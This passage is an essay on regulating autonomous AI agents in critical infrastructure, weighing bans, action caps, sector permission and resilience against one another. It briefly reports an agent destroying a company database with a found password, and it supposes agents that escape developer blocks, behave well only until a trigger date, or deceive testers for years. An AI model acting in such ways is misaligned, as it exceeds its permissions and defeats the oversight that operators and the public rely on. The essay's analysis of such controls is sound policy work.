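The company could also adopt the agent immediately and spend €2 million a year keeping up its old staff's skills. That would cost €4 million over two years and avoid most of the €200 million. (All these figures are invented.) So the fourth premise is at least as good an argument for preserving a fallback as for keeping agents out. But a fallback doesn't undo harm the agent causes before anyone stops it, so the argument for keeping agents out is strongest where that harm could be very large.

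### The case against building fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limit on agents, whatever their use. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
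| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, if no limits remain |

They collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how each benefit and harm would change as agents gained autonomy. In their analysis, several benefits grew, including efficiency and help for users, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy.

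The fifth and highest level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs its own code, raises the most concern. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fifth-level agent could write code that gets around such a block in a way its developers never considered. It could also combine several actions that each look safe into something harmful.

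Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980 as a warning. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and found there was no attack. This is a good argument against letting one system launch missiles, but people needed the other systems to find the error, and a person who sees only the faulty screen may do no better than a machine.

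"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This conclusion is easier to defend because the paper doesn't deny that autonomy in general is useful. An airport might gain a great deal from an agent that rebooks 5,000 people in ten minutes, but that agent doesn't need to write unrestricted code. The paper explains why risk should rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail, so it doesn't show how fast the risk rises.

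Mitchell and colleagues' top level of autonomy also differs from a sovereign agent. The rebooking agent would be a multi-step agent if it used a fixed set of booking tools, even if it ran for years without approval, so a ban on the top level would not cover it. Mitchell and colleagues do want people to keep reliable ways to override agents at lower levels, but that requirement does not limit how long an agent may run before someone checks it.

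### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes that regulators license agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. The aim is to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but a regulator could use the same method against smaller disasters.

Current rules often rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami argues that this approach misses agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning at length while they work. Such reasoning is difficult to measure because one agent can store its results for another to use, so it is easier to count agents' actions.

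The licensing would work like this:

1. The developer lists every action the agent may take, which Osogami calls its action space. The list leaves out anything that could cause a catastrophe on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. People gather evidence on sequences of up to T − 1 actions until they are satisfied that the risk is very low.
3. The regulator then allows T actions in a row, on the reasoning that one more ordinary action from a safe situation should add little risk.
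4. After T actions the agent must stop or consult a person, and it may continue only under careful supervision.
5. If sequences of T actions also prove very safe, the limit can rise again.

Osogami gives a mathematical reason for the third step. Suppose every sequence z has a danger score g(z), which nobody knows, and that a sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose also that similar sequences have similar scores:

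|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Here d measures how different the two sequences are. If a sequence scores −1 or lower, any sequence within a distance of 1 of it must score zero or less and is therefore acceptable. In the simplest version, d is the difference in length, so a sequence of 1,001 actions is acceptable if sequences of 1,000 are very safe.

Taken literally, that simplest version can't be right, because it treats any two sequences of 1,000 actions as equally dangerous. Their lengths are the same, so d = 0, even if one consists of web searches and the other of opening valves. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and that the assumptions need support from experience. A measure that compared what the actions do would be more accurate, but regulators would find it much harder to write into a rule.

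For the imaginary rebooking agent, a developer might submit the following.

| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| Action space | Search for seats, issue or cancel one ticket, message one passenger |
| Autonomy limit | 100 tickets issued or cancelled in a row, with searches and messages not counted |
| Safety evidence | Results of shorter sequences in simulations, trials and earlier snowstorms |

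The definition of an action matters as much as the limit. Osogami would count mainly actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software or machines. But if "rebook everyone on this flight" counted as one action, the agent could change 18,000 tickets before reaching a limit of 100. Developers would propose the definitions, so they would have a reason to bundle many changes into one action. A regulator could prevent this by writing the definitions itself for each industry.

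Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down when they reach a limit. For infrastructure, a separate program should count the actions, because an agent that makes mistakes can also miscount.

### Sequences split between agents

A company could easily avoid a limit of 100 actions per agent by dividing a job of 1,000 actions among ten agents. Osogami would therefore count the agents' actions together, using an action graph that shows which actions led to which. If a planning agent takes 40 actions and passes its results to two others, which take 30 each, the graph contains 100 actions.

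This works if one controller directs all the agents and can stop them. Agents without a central controller would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without communicating.

This gap is serious in infrastructure. The ordering agents in the typhoon experiment never agreed to stock up together, but their orders still drained the importer's stock. Real competitors would be reluctant to share a live record of everything their agents do. Even if they shared it, a regulator would have to decide where one graph ends and another begins. If overflow passengers connect 100 airports and each airport takes 100 actions, the combined graph has 10,000 actions and could exceed any sensible limit.

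### What it takes to show that a sequence is safe

If an agent gets each action right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

chance that n actions all succeed = pⁿ

| Actions in a row | 99.9% reliable per action | 99.999% reliable per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

Even an agent that averages only one mistake per thousand actions will usually make at least one in a sequence of 1,000, if its mistakes are independent. Many mistakes are harmless, and the agent may correct some of its own. Mistakes also tend to have common causes. An agent that misreads one date may misread the next fifty, so real sequences would contain fewer but larger groups of errors than if mistakes were independent.

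A limit of 100 actions restricts how many more actions the agent can take after a mistake before someone has a chance to find it. The agent's chance of completing 1,000 actions without a mistake is still 37%.

In the snowstorm, 5,000 tickets would need 50 reviews under this limit. Ten clerks taking five minutes per review would finish in 25 minutes, compared with more than eight hours if they approved every ticket individually. But each review covers 100 tickets, which leaves three seconds per ticket, so the clerks would probably miss a single bad connection, although they could notice if all the departures were on the wrong day.

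Proving that a sequence is very safe takes a lot of evidence. If a sequence fails with probability q, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below q, testers need enough clean runs to bring this down to 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ q

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one fails. A thousand copies of a simulator could complete 3 million one-minute runs in 50 hours, but the simulator might leave out the situation that causes the agent to fail.

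An airport with 1,000 sequences a day would need more than eight years to collect the same evidence from real work. A hundred airports could do it in a month, but all of them would be exposed to any shared flaw during that month. Raising the limit one action at a time from 100 to 1,000 would take 900 rounds and 2.7 billion clean runs. Regulators could use larger steps, and Osogami suggests that developers could pool their evidence. The proposal is also meant to slow the growth of autonomy.

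Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. With 100,000 sequences a day across a hundred airports, one would fail every ten days on average. That would be acceptable if a failure meant a wrong ticket, but not if it meant a flooded town. The UK's flight-plan software had processed more than 15 million plans before one stopped it. One could infer from that record a failure rate below one in five million. That estimate may well have been accurate, but a single failure still disrupted flights across the country.

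The calculation also assumes that the agent will behave in use as it did in the tests. If it behaves well only until a certain date, 3 million test runs without a failure before that date don't show how it will behave afterwards.

Some of the worst failures need only one action. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's database with a single command, so even a two-action limit would have allowed it. Excluding deletion from the agent's permitted actions would have prevented it. For infrastructure, restricting which actions an agent can take is probably more valuable than limiting how many it can take.

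Operators of physical equipment could also use measurements to decide when an agent must stop. Osogami relies on counting actions because nobody can observe everything that matters in an open-ended environment. But a water company can measure pressure and reservoir levels, so it could make its agent stop whenever one of them leaves a safe range, however many actions the agent has taken.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

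If tests can't establish the chance of a catastrophe, a government might ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates from 272 AI experts from several countries, surveyed in late 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

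For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Their average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. If organisations took practical precautions, the estimates stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

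Across most risks, the experts judged the information, finance and national security sectors to be the most vulnerable. This isn't evidence that water or transport is safe, because the list includes risks, such as false information, that barely involve physical equipment. The experts also thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable groups, and that developers, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

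These figures are easy to misread because the 18 risk categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed disease could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With enough overlap, the combined chance could be as low as that of the most likely risk alone.

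The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, so an expert who expected only the loss would give the same answer as one who expected the deaths, which would be far more serious. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The statistical margin around 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not how close that average is to the truth.

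*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the events involving advanced AI that might need a probability. By contrast, an insurer can estimate how often a drug will damage the liver because doctors know what liver damage looks like. People also tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed disaster scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimated their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A water regulator could ask what would happen if the agents at fifty utilities all failed for a week in August. The underwriters' probability might be little better than a guess, but the regulator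 could discover that all fifty were relying on the same emergency contractor.

The Delphi study is reasonable evidence that many informed people take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and it gives some guidance on which risks to examine first. It can't settle whether agents should be kept out of power stations, because its questions didn't cover autonomous agents running them.

### Objections to keeping agents out

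People cause disasters too. In 1977, a captain began taking off without clearance on a foggy runway in Tenerife, and his jumbo jet hit another, killing 583 people. A fair comparison between agents and human operators has to count the accidents that agents would prevent as well as those they would cause, including failures at many sites at once.

Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants run by people, and each has a serious accident once every 1,000 years on average, so the country expects 0.1 accidents a year. Agents halve the rate of independent accidents at each plant, but they all use the same model, and each year there is a small chance that a flaw in it causes an accident at every plant.

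| Yearly chance of the shared flaw | Expected accidents a year with agents | With people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.10 |

The agents are worse in the first case and much better in the second, but ten years without a serious accident would give almost no evidence about which case is true. Supporters and opponents of limits can therefore agree about the accident record and still disagree about whether to use the agents.

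Delaying deployment also causes harm. If regulators had barred Waymo's cars until someone could prove them safe in every emergency, American cities would probably have had several hundred more injury crashes. Similar delays could leave patients waiting longer for treatment and power grids wasting fuel. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an agent would have helped.

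Human approval may also give less protection than it appears to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that requiring approval of every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers approve actions without scrutiny or the system that uses them loses out to a less safe one that doesn't. This objection is strong for routine actions but weaker for rare and serious ones, such as opening a dam, because a reviewer has time to study each one.

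Another objection is that rivals won't comply. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that other countries can match the most advanced AI within months. Restricting access to powerful models would therefore require ever stricter controls, perhaps including licences for new models and limits on publishing research. Ball similarly objects to bans because an outlawed self-sovereign agent can keep working in secret.

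These are good arguments against trying to stop the spread of AI models, but they are much weaker for infrastructure, where operators choose which agents to connect. A rival's caution about its own water supply also does little to make another country safer. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they compare AI accidents with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power. Many countries turned against it because accidents hurt people nearby.

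Ports and factories are more exposed to foreign competition. If a port in one country cuts its fees by letting agents run the cranes, a more cautious port in a neighbouring country may lose ships. International rules for ports could reduce the pressure to do the same.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change society enormously, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations have to reorganise their work around those products. Electric generators, for example, were widespread for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

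In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier study they listed about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about people, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a sepsis-detection tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

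Events since then fit this prediction only partly. The FAA's routing tool spread nationwide within weeks, and the UAE's plan is ambitious, but the tool only gives advice and the UAE's first agents mostly assist officials. Operators can evidently adopt these systems quickly, but they have been slower to give them authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. A system that misunderstood its instructions would fail those earlier tests. Careful organisations do work this way, but the PocketOS agent was able to destroy a database without earning that trust, by using a password that someone had left in a file.

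They want people to stay in control through methods that don't require approval of each action:

- audits before an agent starts work and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring that calls a person when something unusual happens;
- fail-safes that put equipment into a safe state when the agent malfunctions;
- circuit breakers that stop the agent when a measurement passes a set limit.

They also recommend restricted permissions and reversible actions. They note that engineers already leave the fastest tasks in nuclear reactors to narrow automatic tools, while people control the whole system.

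Narayanan and Kapoor want government policy to focus on resilience, the ability of a service or a society to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies improved their software, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says resilience also helps against slower and more diffuse harms.

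Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of basing policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe. In early 2025 astronomers gave one asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by pursuing an unintended goal, may be similar. The true risk could be zero, and research might show whether it is.

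They make an exception for very widespread agents. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its failure could be catastrophic, and the company going out of business afterwards would be little comfort. They therefore want to prevent such concentration. This is close to the worry about a hundred airports using one agent, although ordinary competition could lead them all to the same agent without any company becoming especially powerful.

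In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, so calling it normal misses the larger question. For a water company, the disagreement matters most if future agents can deceive everyone who tests them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. If they are wrong, audits and years of good behaviour would provide much less protection.

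Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction, but in their 2026 essay they hold extraordinary interventions to a higher standard of justification. They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A limit on agents in power stations would act on harms that haven't happened yet. It needn't show the other two signs, because it would apply to the operator that connects the agent and a parliament could pass it in the usual way. Much of their case against controlling AI models therefore doesn't apply to such a limit.

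### Carnegie's resilience agenda

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky also put resilience first, but they worry more about the pace of adoption. In *Cloud Reassurance* (2024), they studied the dangers of relying on a few cloud providers. In their December 2026 paper, they argue that AI is entering American infrastructure faster than people are learning to protect against its failures. They propose remedies for governments and companies to adopt now, while it is still feasible to reverse course.

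Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps to run power grids and communications networks but also depends on electricity, water and communications. Suppose an agent manages a region's electricity from a data centre in the same region. If a blackout outlasted the data centre's generators, the agent would shut down, and staff would have to restart the grid without it. The operator could keep the agent's computers elsewhere, but the agent would then rely on long-distance communications.

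Security specialists have reached a similar view by considering the threat of attacks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cyber security, argues that keeping equipment working through an attack should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. Attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment, so even a plant that never installs an agent has to prepare for attackers' agents.

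Resilience requires someone to pay for capacity that sits idle most of the time. A power company that trains its staff to run the grid by hand earns no extra income from it in a normal year. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience as well. It needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

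A government could deal with part of this by requiring companies to meet a measurable standard of resilience. For example, it could require every water company to supply 90% of its customers for two weeks a year with its agents switched off, so that no company could save money by dismissing its trained staff.

### Comparing a ban, a cap, permission and resilience

| Policy | What it requires | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
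|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No agent may perform certain functions without approval | Functions where one mistake could kill many people | It also prevents useful work, and someone must define the functions |
| Cap | A person reviews the work after a set number of actions | Mistakes that build up over many steps | One action can be enough, and reviews can become a formality |
| Permission by sector | A regulator approves each kind of use in advance | Industries whose regulators understand the equipment | It is slow and depends on the regulator's skill and independence |
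| Resilience requirements | The operator shows that the service can continue without the agent | Failures that nobody predicted | They don't prevent the first harm |

A ban on all highly autonomous agents in critical infrastructure would be too broad. It would stop an airport from using an agent to rebook passengers, even though the airport could correct most mistakes with refunds and new tickets. Banning agents from changing a chemical plant's safety limits is much easier to justify. Plants already keep those controls separate, so they would lose little.

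Permission by sector allows finer distinctions. An aviation regulator could let an agent assign gates but not move boarding bridges, and could treat a quiet regional airport differently from a major hub. Governments' own use of AI could also require permission. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US government to get approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress can't write rules for every design choice in advance, but it could examine a particular plan. However, a legislature or regulator under political pressure might approve everything.

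A cap on how many actions an agent may take before a review works better as a condition of a specific permission than as a general rule. A water regulator might let an agent adjust pumps without a cap, because staff can reverse those changes. The same regulator might require a review after the agent has closed three main valves, which is few enough for an engineer to check each one properly.

Regulators should probably attach resilience requirements to every permission to use an agent in an essential service, because these requirements don't depend on anyone predicting how the agent will fail. If an operator fails its annual test of running the service without the agent, the regulator could withdraw the permission in stages while the operator retrains its staff, since withdrawing it immediately might cause the outage the test is meant to prevent.

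This combination depends on agents being roughly as safe in use as they appear in tests. If there were good evidence that advanced agents could hide dangerous behaviour for years, regulators could no longer trust the agents' records, and a wider ban would be much more reasonable. If researchers learned to detect such behaviour reliably, regulators could allow more autonomy than they should today.

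None of the four policies automatically limits how many operators use the same model, so a regulator would also have to track each model's total use. For example, it might refuse further permissions once water companies serving a third of the population relied on one model, unless other companies could supply those customers if the model failed. Companies refused permission might have to buy a less reliable agent, so the rule would make ordinary faults slightly more common but the worst possible failure less severe.
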